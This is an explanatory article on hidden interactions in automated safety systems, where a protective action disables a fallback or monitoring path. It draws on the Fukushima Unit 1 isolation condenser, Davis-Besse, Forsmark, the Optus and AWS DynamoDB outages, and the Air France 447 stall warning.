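# Hidden interactions in automated safety systems that disable fallback or monitoring paths

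## What a hidden interaction is

A hidden interaction is an effect of one system on another that the design and procedures did not allow for and that appears only under certain conditions. In automated safety systems, a step that protects against one danger often also disables the backup needed for another, or the instrument that would show the problem. This can happen in industrial plants, computer services and pipelines run by AI agents. At Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, on 11 March 2011, a circuit that guarded against a broken pipe sent a closing signal to the valves of an emergency cooling system, and the control room had no working lamp to show it.

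### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

A reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser to remove that heat when closed steam valves cut the reactor off from its turbine. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a large tank of water, condenses and runs back to the reactor. The water in the tank slowly boils, and its steam leaves through two vents in the building's wall.

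Each of these two loops, A and B, had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed vessel around the reactor) and two outside. In standby, three were open and the fourth, on the return line, was closed. Opening the fourth valve started the cooling, and it opened automatically once reactor pressure had stayed at 7.13 megapascals or more for 15 seconds. Both loops started this way at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. At about 15:03 the operators stopped them because they judged that the reactor would otherwise cool faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour. From then on, they opened and closed loop A's return valve to keep the pressure steady.

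The loops carry reactor steam out of the containment, so a broken pipe could drain the reactor and spill radioactive steam. The designers therefore put pressure sensors on the inner and outer sides of a bend in the pipe. If the pipe breaks, the steam speeds up, which raises the pressure on the outer side relative to the inner. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee (2011), traces the wiring from these sensors. (TEPCO, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, ran the plant.) Normally a direct current flows through a detection circuit and holds a relay in place. When the pressure ratio passes three to one, the circuit opens and the current stops. The relay then drops onto a contact in a second circuit, which starts the motors that close every open valve.

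A flat battery also stops the current, and the valve closes. Engineers designed it this way deliberately and call such an arrangement failsafe. If the danger is a leak, closing the valve unnecessarily is better than failing to close it when needed.

Then the tsunami flooded the power panels, and Unit 1 had no alternating current (AC) or direct current (DC) from about 15:37. The loss of current in the detection circuit triggered the closing signal, although the committee found no evidence of a pipe break that would have impaired the condenser.

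After the signal to close the valves, their motors needed another 20 to 30 seconds of power. This came from two further supplies, a 125-volt DC system for the outer valves and AC for the inner ones. If a motor lost its supply before the detection circuit did, its valve stayed where it was. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) describes the shutdown as an unanticipated side effect of the failsafe logic and contrasts it with neighboring Unit 2, where the operators had started a different cooling system, driven by reactor steam, just before the power failed. That system's valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days with nobody able to control it.

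At Unit 1 the operators could not tell what had happened. The valve lamps in the control room were dark, and nobody could remember whether the return valve had been open or closed when the power failed. A reading of reactor pressure or water level starts at a transmitter in the reactor building, travels as a small current to a converter behind the control panel, and ends at a display, a computer and, for some readings, an alarm. The transmitters run on 24-volt DC, according to the Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, part of its final report. Pressure gauges on racks inside the reactor building work without electricity, but someone has to walk in and read them.

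Some signs did reach the operators. From 16:42 to 16:56 a level gauge worked again and showed the water falling. At about 17:50 operators on their way to check the condenser tank turned back at the doors of the reactor building because their radiation meter had gone off its scale. At 18:18 a few lamps lit up again and showed that a valve that should have been open was closed. The operators opened both outer valves of loop A and went outside to look for steam. They could not see the vents from where they stood, but they saw a little steam above the roof, then none. At 18:25 they shut the return valve again. According to the Investigation Committee's interim report, they feared that the tank was running dry and the pipes might burst; the National Research Council considers the reason unclear. Nobody refilled the tank, and seven months later it was still about 65% full.

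By around 18:30 the control room had understood that the condenser was not working. The site's emergency centre did not realise this until 23:50. It had heard that the valves had been opened, but not that they had been closed.

### Where the investigations differ

The best evidence that the closing signal worked is that TEPCO's staff found the outer supply valve of loop B fully closed, although no operator had closed it. The position of the inner valves is less certain. TEPCO's check of the circuits in April 2011 indicated that they were partly open, and the government committee supposed that their AC supply had failed while they were still moving. A separate commission, set up by the Diet (Japan's parliament), rejected this. It saw no possible scenario in which AC had outlasted DC, and it denied that closed inner valves explained why loop A failed to respond to the operators.

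Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, reviewed the dispute in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). It concluded that the government committee's scenario was possible but hard to confirm because it is unclear exactly when each power panel failed. In its view, the outer supply valves of both loops closed, the inner valves of loop B stayed open, and the position of loop A's inner valves remains unclear. The National Research Council, relying on a retired General Electric engineer, thought that loop A's inner valves had closed most of the way. Being certain would require an inspection inside the containment.

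The government committee thought that Unit 1 lost almost all its cooling soon after the tsunami, and that the operators' later valve movements made hardly any difference. The water left in the tank supports this, since a condenser that was cooling the core would have boiled much of it away. But according to the committee's footnotes, reactor pressure had just begun to rise when the power failed, which suggests that the operators had the return valve closed at that moment. If so, loop A was already idle when the flood came, and the effect of the closing signal was to keep the operators from restarting it.

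That chance mattered because the tank held enough water for about six hours without refilling. But using it would have meant opening the return valve without power to its motor. Some DC power came back around 18:00, but the committee thought it highly possible that the water in the reactor had already fallen below the top of the fuel by then. The closing signal looks like one serious cause among several, and it is probably too much to say that Unit 1 would have survived without it.

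### The basic terms

The case supplies an example of each term that the analysis of such events needs.

| Term | Meaning | At Unit 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic action | A step that a control or protection system takes without a person's command | The detection circuit trips and the motors close the valves |
| Fallback path | The equipment, software or human action that should take over when the normal means fails | The isolation condenser |
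| Monitoring path | Everything between a condition and the person or program that must learn of it | Transmitter, converter, level display, valve lamps, alarms |
| Demand | An occasion that calls for a fallback or a monitor | Loss of all AC power while the fuel still gives off heat |
| Interlock | Logic that permits or blocks an action depending on the state of something else | A tripped detection circuit blocks the command that opens the valves at high reactor pressure |
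| Inhibit | A setting or rule that stops an alarm or automatic action from operating; a "bypass" when a person applies it to a protective function | With a valve's switch on "fully open" instead of "auto", the detection circuit cannot close that valve |
| Lockout | A state in which equipment will not start until someone resets it | The closing signal stays in force until an operator presses a reset button |
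| Silent period | The time between the loss of a function and the moment someone notices | About three hours in the control room, about eight in the emergency centre |

The interlock and the lockout conflict here, because high reactor pressure should start the condenser but a tripped detection circuit blocks the start. The block is correct if there is a real leak. Otherwise, only a person at the control panel can restore the condenser, and that person has to know that the circuit has tripped. When the power failed, nobody in the control room or the emergency centres thought of this.

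### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened a programme on this class of event, which it called "systems interaction", in 1978, four years after its advisory committee raised the matter. *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources* (Murphy, Casada and colleagues, 1985) uses a three-part definition from the NRC. The initiating event is a failure, an action or an inaction in one system, component or structure. It propagates, so that some other system acts or fails to act. The dependency through which it propagates is "unanticipated or inconspicuous".

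At Unit 1, the initiating event was the loss of DC power to the detection circuit, which propagated through the relay to the valve motors. The condenser, an emergency system, depended on a small instrument power supply to stay available.

The NRC speaks of an *adverse* system interaction when the result degrades a safety function or the information that operators need. It sorts these by what couples the systems:

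- Functional coupling runs through shared equipment or a physical connection. At the St. Lucie plant in 1975, the relays that had to disconnect loads after a loss of outside power themselves ran on outside power.
- Spatial coupling runs through a shared place, such as a room, a drain or an air duct. At Oyster Creek in 1980, a maintenance error set off the fire sprinklers, and the water disabled the motors of the pumps that spray the reactor core.
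- Induced human action means that a fault in the plant leads an operator to do the wrong thing, or hinders the right one. At Three Mile Island in 1979, inadequate instruments led an operator to shut off the emergency water injection.

A real event can fit more than one category. The interaction at Unit 1 was functional in its wiring, but seawater triggered it by reaching panels on the lower floors of two buildings. The closing of the return valve at 18:25 looks much like the third kind.

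### What does not count

Most failures are not hidden interactions. Unit 1 also had a high-pressure injection system, which needed a battery-driven oil pump to start. When the flood disabled the battery, the system's lamp faded out and the operators at once concluded that the system was unavailable. This was an ordinary failure caused by a dependency everyone knew about. The flood's overall effect was a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. A common-cause failure can trigger a hidden interaction, but doesn't always.

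A known trade-off is harder to distinguish from a hidden interaction. The inner valves had AC motors because these withstand heat and pressure inside the containment better than DC motors do. Operators could not control the valves without AC power, which anyone choosing the motors could have worked out. Closing the valves on loss of DC power was also a deliberate choice. What happened could therefore be called a trade-off that went badly, but nobody seems to have weighed the choice for the situation that arose. The emergency procedures did not cover the loss of all AC and DC power, and they were written on the assumption that the instruments would work. A consequence is hidden, for practical purposes, when the people who design and run the plant have not considered it under the conditions in which it matters, even if a wiring diagram shows it plainly.

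The definition excludes deliberate sabotage and random human error, both of which Murphy and colleagues exclude from induced human action. A hidden interaction occurs when its conditions coincide, whereas a saboteur using the same wiring would choose the moment.

### Why it can stay dormant for years

A hidden interaction can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary testing rarely brings the necessary conditions together. Suppose a technician cuts the current in the detection circuit and the valves close, so the circuit passes its test. On another day, the return valve opens at high pressure, and the condenser passes too. Both results are correct, but neither test shows whether the condenser is still available when the detection circuit has lost its supply. That question comes up only when the plant has no power and needs the condenser.

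The order in which the supplies fail also matters. The three supplies at Unit 1 can fail in six orders. The inner valves can close only in the three orders where the instrument supply fails before the AC supply, and all four valves can close only in the two where the instrument supply fails first. Even then, the time between failures must be long enough for the motors to finish closing the valves. A test that cuts the supplies in one order does not test the other five.

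Design reviews can also miss these interactions, since reviewers often examine a plant one system at a time and the specialists for each system may talk little to one another. Operating experience doesn't reveal them either when a fallback seldom runs. Nobody on the Unit 1 shift had seen the isolation condenser operate before that day, and some knew of the roar and the jets of steam at its vents only from older colleagues. Murphy and colleagues collected 235 adverse interactions, and tests had revealed only about one in ten of those that had actually occurred.

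In one event from that survey, at Oyster Creek in September 1973, the plant lost station power and its emergency diesel generators started as intended. Operators shut them down when power returned. When the power failed again, the generators would not start, because a design flaw put a generator into lockout if it was shut down after a fast start. A test that started a generator once and then stopped it would not have revealed the flaw.

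## Ways an automatic action can disable a fallback

The diesel generators at Oyster Creek started when the plant first needed them, but a lockout then kept them from starting again. This is one of five ways automatic actions tend to disable a fallback. Events often combine several of them, and the Davis-Besse event in Ohio in June 1985 involved at least three.

### Protection against one hazard isolates the remedy for another

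A valve that closes to stop a leak also stops any useful flow through the pipe. Such closures cut off steam to the isolation condenser at Fukushima Unit 1 and incoming cooling water at Davis-Besse.

Davis-Besse is a pressurised-water reactor. Hot water from the core passes through two steam generators, where it loses heat by boiling a separate supply of water called feedwater. Decay heat is removed the same way after a shutdown. Two main pumps normally supply the feedwater, and the fallback is a pair of auxiliary pumps, each driven by its own small steam turbine. Without feedwater, steam generators of this make can boil dry in as little as five minutes.

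A control system watches for broken pipes and for loss of feedwater, and these call for opposite responses. If the water level in a steam generator is low, the system starts the auxiliary pumps and sends water in. If the steam pressure is low, the likely cause is a broken steam pipe, and the system keeps water out of that generator so as not to feed the break. The control system has two channels, one for each steam generator, and the trouble lies in how they combine:

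1. On low pressure in generator 1, channel 1 closes that generator's auxiliary feedwater valve and connects pump 1 to generator 2.
2. On low pressure in generator 2, channel 2 does the reverse.
3. A low-pressure signal takes priority over a low-level signal.
4. If both channels have a low-pressure signal, both valves close, and each pump is connected to a generator that the other channel has just shut off.

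Each channel's action makes sense only if the other generator is intact.

The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes the events of 9 June 1985. At 1:35 a.m. one main feedwater pump sped up and shut itself off, and the reactor shut itself down half a minute later. Both main steam valves then closed, although nothing required them to. This cut off the steam that drove the second main pump, which had stopped delivering water by about 1:40. An operator saw the water levels in the two steam generators falling and decided to start the auxiliary system by hand before the automatic signal arrived. The controls were five identical sets of buttons, mounted at knee height on a back panel. He pressed the pair for low pressure instead of the pair for low level, and both generators lost their auxiliary feedwater.

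The automatic start was already under way. Channel 1 had tripped on low level four seconds before he pressed the buttons, and channel 2 tripped five seconds after he pressed them. Because low pressure had priority over low level, neither signal could restore the flow.

The shift supervisor noticed and corrected the mistake within about a minute. The two valves should then have reopened but stayed shut, and the operators could not open them from the control room. Both auxiliary pumps had also tripped by then. The plant had no feedwater for nearly 12 minutes, both steam generators essentially boiled dry, and the reactor water rose to about 311 °C, compared with a normal 288 °C after a trip. Operators ran to the locked pump and valve rooms and got the equipment working by hand. There was no major damage. According to one analysis for the plant, which used conservative assumptions, the core would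 have begun to uncover about 37 minutes after a complete loss of feedwater if nobody had acted.

The NRC team's account of the design shows a problem beyond the wrong button. A real break in a steam pipe, upstream of the main steam valves, would at first lower the pressure in both steam generators. Both auxiliary valves would close, as they did that night. The main steam valves would close too, the intact generator would regain pressure, and its auxiliary valve would have to reopen to let water in. So even in the accident the system was built for, all auxiliary feedwater would be cut off for a moment, and restoring it would depend on a valve reopening. Yet Toledo Edison, which ran the plant, had specified the valves' safety function as closing only. The plant's safety analysis report described the control system without mentioning that it moved these valves.

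The NRC's *Issue 122*, which followed from the team's findings, listed the failure of these valves in the closed position and the difficulty of restarting the turbines as candidates for short-term action.

An administrative safeguard had also weakened the plant's defences months earlier. Davis-Besse had an electric startup pump that could feed the steam generators and needed no steam to run. Its pipes ran through both auxiliary pump rooms, and in 1984 Toledo Edison realised that nobody had analysed the effects of a pipe burst there. The company proposed keeping the startup pump isolated, and the NRC agreed. From January 1985, four valves were kept closed and the fuses were left out. Operators had previously been able to start the pump with one switch, but on the night of the event the assistant shift supervisor had to visit four places in the plant. He did it in about four minutes, while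 colleagues who later walked through the same steps needed 15 to 20. The change removed a real hazard to the auxiliary pumps but made their best substitute slower to start. In the analyses that Toledo Edison supplied, every case that ended well assumed the startup pump was available.

This mechanism can be found in the system's documentation. The description of one safety function lists a valve, breaker or switch that must close, while the description of another requires the same component to be open, or omits it, so that the specification covers only one direction. It also helps to check what happens when the isolating signal appears on every redundant train at once, because logic that shifts the load to another train cannot work when no other train is available.

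### Trips that protect the equipment stop the backup

Machines have protective trips that shut them down before they damage themselves. During a test or in ordinary service, losing a machine for an hour is better than wrecking it, but in an emergency the reverse can be true. A trip can disable a backup machine when an emergency starts it, the start itself or a faulty sensor produces a reading outside the limits, and the trip shuts the machine down while the emergency continues.

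Torque switches kept the two valves at Davis-Besse from reopening. A torque switch cuts off a valve's motor when the motor has to push too hard. Because a valve needs the hardest push at the start of opening, especially with high pressure on one side, a bypass contact disables the switch for the first part of the travel. Toledo Edison's troubleshooting found that the contacts on both valves restored the protection too early. One contact was set close to the value in the procedure, but that value was probably wrong. Someone had set the other far from its specified value.

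The company then repeated the openings with pressure across the valves. One valve failed to open in one of three attempts at about 7.2 megapascals. The other opened at 2.4 megapascals and barely opened at 5.2, and at 7.2 it failed twice in a row. The company calculated that opening required 2.9 horsepower and that 4.0 was available. If that is right, the protection stopped motors that could have opened the valves.

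The same valve had failed to reopen in March 1984. Engineers guessed at the time that the motor had driven it too far shut, so they changed the closing torque. They then tested the valve without pressure across it, which could not show whether their guess was right.

The auxiliary pumps stopped on overspeed trips, which keep a turbine from running fast enough to break up. Here the leading explanation, which Toledo Edison still had to confirm with hot tests when the NRC reported in July 1985, ties the trips to the mistaken low-pressure signal. That signal makes each turbine draw steam from the opposite steam generator, through long horizontal pipes. Steam condenses in those pipes, slugs of hot water reach the turbine, and the water flashes to steam in the nozzles and speeds it up. Nobody had ever tested the pumps with steam from those pipes alone. So the first automatic action may have cut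 off the water and also caused the second automatic action that stopped the pumps. Only a person standing at the turbine could undo the trip, and two equipment operators struggled with it until a more experienced colleague arrived with a valve wrench. (The chain began, according to *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, with a failed capacitor.)

A simpler example is the emergency diesel at Unit 1 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which its own protective trips shut down when the plant needed it. On 20 March 1990 a truck in the switchyard backed into a support and knocked out the power line feeding the unit's safety equipment. The reactor was shut down for refuelling with its water level lowered, and one of the two emergency diesels was out for maintenance. The other diesel started, ran for a little over a minute and tripped. Operators restarted it, and it tripped again.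 The third time they used the emergency start, which bypasses most of the protective trips, and the engine kept running. By then 36 minutes had passed, and the water in the reactor had warmed from about 32 to 58 °C. The NRC's investigators thought the most likely cause was a set of faulty temperature switches in the engine's cooling water, and the engine had apparently not been overheating.

Designers commonly bypass most engine trips in an emergency, but this only helps if the bypass applies to the type of start that actually occurs. At Vogtle, the automatic start after the loss of power left some trips active that the manual emergency start bypassed. Designers also can't bypass every trip, because an engine that has lost its oil will soon stop anyway and may then be beyond repair.

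A precaution can also cause a trip. In May 1983, high winds and snow were disturbing the outside power supply at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado while one of the plant's two diesel generators was out for maintenance. Operators started the other diesel early and connected it to a safety bus (a set of conductors that feeds the safety equipment) in parallel with the outside supply. According to Murphy and colleagues, an overload then cut off the outside supply and tripped the diesel's breaker. The plant was left with no alternating current except what its batteries could provide through inverters. The overload could not have reached the diesel if it had stayed disconnected.

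To find this mechanism, a reviewer can list every trip on the backup and mark which ones remain active after an automatic start and which after a manual start. Trips are suspect if they rely on a single sensor or respond to readings that are normal in the first minute of a cold start. The location of the reset also matters, because clearing a trip from the control room takes seconds, whereas the reset at Davis-Besse was three levels down under a padlocked hatch.

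### Lockouts and leftover states

Some fallbacks work when they start from standby but fail if an earlier automatic action has changed their state. The action leaves a latch set, a timer running or a valve out of position, and that state persists after the condition that justified the action has cleared. The fallback is then no longer in standby when it is next needed.

The lockout at Oyster Creek is the clearest example. The plant first lost power while operators were switching from one transformer to another, and between the two power failures everything appeared to have gone well.

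At Unit 1 of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, in November 1979, the conflict took about two seconds. Murphy and colleagues give the order:

1. The voltage sagged, and a protective signal opened the breaker that connected a diesel generator to its emergency bus.
2. A timer held the "open" signal for two seconds, although the breaker had opened well before that.
3. With the breaker open, other logic stripped the non-essential loads from the bus, as it should before a generator takes over.
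4. Once the loads were off, the breaker immediately received a signal to close.
5. "Open" and "close" were now present together, and the breaker locked out. The emergency bus had no power.

Each of these steps is defensible. Holding the trip signal for a moment ensures that the breaker opens, and an emergency supply needs to reclose quickly. The lockout on contradictory commands protects the breaker, which can destroy itself if it keeps opening and closing onto a fault. The only flaw was in the timing, because the reclosing logic was faster than the timer on the trip signal. A slower load-shedding relay would probably have hidden this flaw.

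Earlier events can also affect whether a load sequencer works. After a loss of power, a diesel generator cannot take all the large pumps at once, so a sequencer connects them in order. In 1976 Davis-Besse's staff found that their sequencer could fail to restart a safety pump if a pipe break and a loss of power came after someone had stopped the diesel by hand. Two years later they found that it could also fail if the diesel was already supplying its bus and feeding power back into the bus upstream. A different problem was found at North Anna in Virginia in 1980. A safety injection signal (which starts emergency cooling water to the core) could start the diesel, and if outside power then failed, the running generator could connect while the motors on the bus still held a residual voltage out of phase with its own. This could damage a good deal of safety equipment. All these problems were found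 by analysis before they occurred in a real demand.

At Davis-Besse in 1985, the signal that closed the main steam valves cleared itself after about three seconds, but the valves kept closing. Preparing the steam system to reopen them normally takes at least half an hour, so the plant lost its second main pump for the rest of the event. Toledo Edison suspected that a pressure wave in the steam generators had caused the signal. The control system's level sensors shared sensing lines with other level instruments, which the company had recently replaced. Unlike the old instruments, the new ones did not damp such waves, so a wave may have reached the control system's sensors strongly enough to cause a false signal.

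The common sign of these interactions is a response that depends on earlier events as well as present conditions. In a logic diagram, it appears wherever a signal lasts longer than its cause, an action continues after its signal ends, or two automatic commands can reach the same device. In an operating history, it appears as equipment that "started normally" and was then stopped. It is useful to ask what conditions must be met for a *second* start, ten seconds or ten minutes after the first.

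### The normal supply is degraded but not lost

Switchover logic needs a rule for deciding that the normal supply has failed. A supply can become useless long before its voltage reaches zero or its signal disappears, but designers usually assume a complete failure. When the supply only degrades, the equipment can fail or perform badly without triggering the switchover, so a working backup goes unused.

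In the summer of 1976, undervoltage protection failed in two opposite ways at Unit 2 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut. First, low grid voltage degraded several safety systems, but the plant did not transfer to its emergency supply because grid power had not been lost completely. Staff then changed the settings of the undervoltage relays. With the new settings, the relays shed safety loads from the emergency buses, so the buses could not supply them. According to Murphy and colleagues, the NRC reviewed the two events and required changes in undervoltage protection.

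The pair shows why this mechanism is hard to remove by adjusting the threshold. Large motors pull the voltage down for a few seconds whenever they start, so a relay sensitive enough to detect a mildly weak grid may also react to an ordinary start. Making it less sensitive may cause it to miss the weak grid. A time delay partly distinguishes the two, but the equipment has to survive the low voltage during the delay.

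A 1979 review at Rancho Seco in California found a worse arrangement, in which two detectors with different limits monitored the same condition. Low grid voltage would have operated the undervoltage relays, which could disconnect the plant's buses, without actuating the separate logic for loss of normal power. The buses could therefore have lost their weak grid supply without the replacement supply starting.

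In 2012 the problem recurred in a form that changing a voltage setting could not fix. Power arrives at a plant on three wires, or phases, and on 30 January a broken insulator left one of them open at Unit 2 of the Byron plant in Illinois. Each safety bus had two undervoltage relays, one measuring the voltage between phases A and B and the other between B and C. To avoid false alarms, the logic required both relays to detect low voltage. With phase C open, the second relay measured low voltage but the first measured normal voltage, so the buses stayed connected to a supply that the motors could not run on. Pumps tripped on overcurrent, and the diesels did not take over. After about eight minutes the operators diagnosed the fault and opened the breakers to the outside supply by hand. The buses then lost all power, and the diesels took over as designed.

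Requiring both relays to detect a fault before a transfer protects against a needless one when a single relay breaks. This works only if both relays can detect every fault that matters, and here one relay could not detect the fault because of where it was wired.

Mobile phones follow a similar rule for emergency calls. If a phone's own network is unavailable, it should place the call over another carrier's network. On 8 November 2023, Optus, one of Australia's three large mobile carriers, lost its national network for much of the day. A burst of routing changes had exceeded preset limits in its core routers, and the routers disconnected themselves, a trip of the kind already described. Many emergency calls should still have got through on rival networks, but the Australian communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency number. This was partly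 because some Optus towers kept transmitting after they lost their connection to the core. Phones in range of those towers had a signal but no service, and the signal made them less likely to try another network. The official review recommended, among other things, that carriers make towers stop transmitting when they lose the core, which engineers call "wilting".

That remedy resembles what the Byron operators did, since both bring in the backup by shutting off the faulty supply completely. Engineers can recognise the mechanism in advance by comparing what the switchover logic measures with what the user of the supply needs. At Optus, the logic checked for a radio signal, but callers needed their calls to connect. The Byron logic switched only when two voltages were low, although the motors needed three good ones. Wherever the logic relies on a proxy, the supply can probably degrade in some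 way that the proxy doesn't detect.

### The backup depends on what has failed

In the last of the five ways, supply A fails and backup B has to replace it, but a small part of B takes its power, data or permission from A. The part is usually so minor that nobody thinks of it as a dependency. B's main machine has its own fuel and cooling, but it depends on the failed supply through a relay or a sensor.

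At St. Lucie, a minor part, the load-shedding relay, ran on outside power. A generator can't connect to a bus that still carries all its loads, so the control logic requires load shedding first. When the outside supply failed, the relay lost power and the loads stayed on, so even a diesel generator in perfect condition could not have powered the bus again.

Batteries cause a harder version of this problem, because breakers commonly need direct current to open or close. A 1978 report found that two supposedly redundant diesel generators at the Hatch plant in Georgia could both fail if one battery failed. One generator needed the battery to run. The other could run without it, but certain equipment could not then be disconnected from that generator, and the extra load would have overwhelmed it after a loss of outside power. A reviewer who traced only what each generator needed to run would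 have missed this second dependency.

Something similar happened at Unit 2 of the Zion plant in Illinois in September 1976. The plant lost direct current and the turbine tripped, but the breaker that connects the main generator to the grid could not open without direct current. The main feedwater pumps, which were meant to stop when that breaker opened, kept running and overfed the steam generators. Other breakers also failed to open, and a diesel generator caught fire from the overload.

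A later case, at Unit 1 of the Forsmark plant in Sweden on 25 July 2006, combined this mechanism with an equipment trip. Each of the plant's four safety trains had an uninterruptible supply that took power from the grid, kept a battery charged, and converted direct current back to alternating current, so that the instruments and controls would keep working if outside power was lost. A short circuit in the switchyard caused a dip in voltage followed by a surge. In two trains, the surge reached the uninterruptible supplies, which shut down to protect themselves and cut the instruments off from the battery. Outside power to the safety buses then failed, and all four diesel generators started. Before a generator connects to its bus, the control logic needs a signal that the engine has reached speed. In the two affected trains, that signal depended on the supply that had shut down, so two diesels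 ran at full speed without powering anything until the operators connected them by hand about 22 minutes later.

The other two trains were enough to cool the reactor, which supports the four-train design. However, the supplies in all four trains were of the same type, and nothing in the design seems to have guaranteed that two of them would survive the surge.

This mechanism is in one respect the easiest to search for, because the dependency always exists and someone can trace it on a drawing, but it's hard to know how far to trace. The faults at St. Lucie and Forsmark were in *permissives*, the small signals that must be present before a large action may happen. These are easier to overlook than the large flows, such as fuel, coolant and main power. It helps to check where each permissive gets its power during an emergency, because the source may differ from the one used on an ordinary day.

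### A computing case: DynamoDB, October 2025

An automatic action can also disable a fallback in a system made only of software. DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many of Amazon's other services depend on it. On the night of 19 to 20 October 2025, its main address in the Northern Virginia region stopped working, which took down many websites and apps. Amazon's summary of the event describes the cause in enough detail to trace it.

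Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates its name into the numerical addresses of load balancers, machines that spread traffic over many servers. The list of healthy load balancers changes constantly, so Amazon had automated the updates. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers to use and the share of traffic for each. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plan to the live DNS records. Amazon ran three independent Enactors in separate data-centre zones so that updates would continue if one or two failed.

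Two protections mattered. Before an Enactor began to apply a plan, it checked that the plan was newer than the one in force. After it finished, it ran a cleanup that deleted plans many generations old. The failure then went as follows:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it newer than the plan in force, and began work. It met unusual delays and had to retry several addresses.
2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing newer plans.
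3. A second Enactor picked up one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The first Enactor finally reached the main DynamoDB address and applied its plan, by now very old, over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran and was out of date by this point.
5. The second Enactor's cleanup found that old plan, judged it by its age and deleted it. The plan was now the live one, and all the addresses for DynamoDB in the region disappeared with it.
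6. The deletion left the records in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply any further plan.

The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m. and manually restored them by 2:25 a.m.

Step 5 caused the outage, but step 6 disabled the fallback. New plans were arriving all the time, so the empty record would have been a brief nuisance if the next plan had replaced it. Three Enactors were available to make that replacement. They ran in separate places and could fail independently, but all three had to start from the same stored record of which plan was active. Once the cleanup had damaged that stored record, the extra Enactors gave no protection. As in the plant cases, a leftover state had blocked the repair, and the backups depended on the thing that had failed.

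The cleanup also resembles the low-pressure signal at Davis-Besse. It guarded against one problem, the build-up of stale plans, and relied on the nearly always true assumption that a very old plan is not in use. It tested the plan's age instead of whether the plan was live. Checking whether the plan was live at the moment of deletion would have prevented this particular failure. So would repeating the age check for each address instead of once at the start, provided that the check and the update happened as a single step.

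The disruption continued after the records were restored. Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual servers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it through regular checks that depend on DynamoDB. During the outage, leases expired, and machines without leases could not accept new virtual servers. When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager tried to renew so many leases at once that the work timed out and went back into the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this condition. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the lease manager, and had restored the leases by 5:28 a.m.

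New virtual servers then started before the network had received their settings. This caused health checks on one type of load balancer to fail even though the machines were healthy, so the automation took working capacity out of service. It restored the capacity when the next check passed and removed it again when one failed. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, which stopped the removal of healthy machines. Amazon also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition between them.

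## Ways an automatic action can disable monitoring

Amazon's health checks failed on healthy machines, but the engineers could see this and turn off the automatic failover. They would have had no reason to act if the automation had hidden the problem. Automation can break a monitoring path in at least four ways. Most of them leave the display looking normal, which people naturally take as a sign that nothing is wrong.

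### A validity rule silences the warning

Sensors sometimes give nonsensical readings, and a warning system that acted on every reading would raise many false alarms. Designers therefore add validity rules, which discard a reading when it, or a related one, looks impossible. These rules can suppress a real warning when the danger itself produces readings that look impossible.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. A stall warning sounds when small vanes on the fuselage measure too large an angle of attack.

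An angle-of-attack vane needs moving air to align it. The aircraft's systems therefore reject the angle as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, according to the investigators' early account in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*. Below 30 knots, they also reject the speed measurement. Ignoring the angle makes sense during taxiing, when the vanes may point in any direction and the crew doesn't need a stall warning.

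The measured speed came from Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10 a.m. UTC, at about 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked them, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected. The flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode without the A330's usual automatic protection against stalling, so the crew now depended on the stall warning. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled.

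The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the validity rule came into play:

1. The angle of attack passed 40 degrees, and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Air now met the probes from well below, so the measured speed dropped under 60 knots.
2. The systems discarded the angle and the warning stopped, although the stall was deeper than before.
3. More than half a minute later, the pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do. The angle decreased and the measured speed became valid again.
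4. The angle was still far above the limit, so the warning restarted.

Anyone judging by the sound would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall. The captain returned to the cockpit from his rest break only seconds before the warning stopped, so he had little chance to connect the warning with what the aircraft was doing.

It's unclear how far this misled the crew. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the buffeting or the stall, so nobody can show that they were following the sound. The A330 also did not display the angle of attack to them directly. The warning had sounded for almost a minute before the rule silenced it, but France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, suggested that the pilots may not have registered it because they were under great stress and absorbed in what they saw. AINonline's *Air France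 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012) says they may also have mistaken the buffeting and noise for signs of flying too fast.

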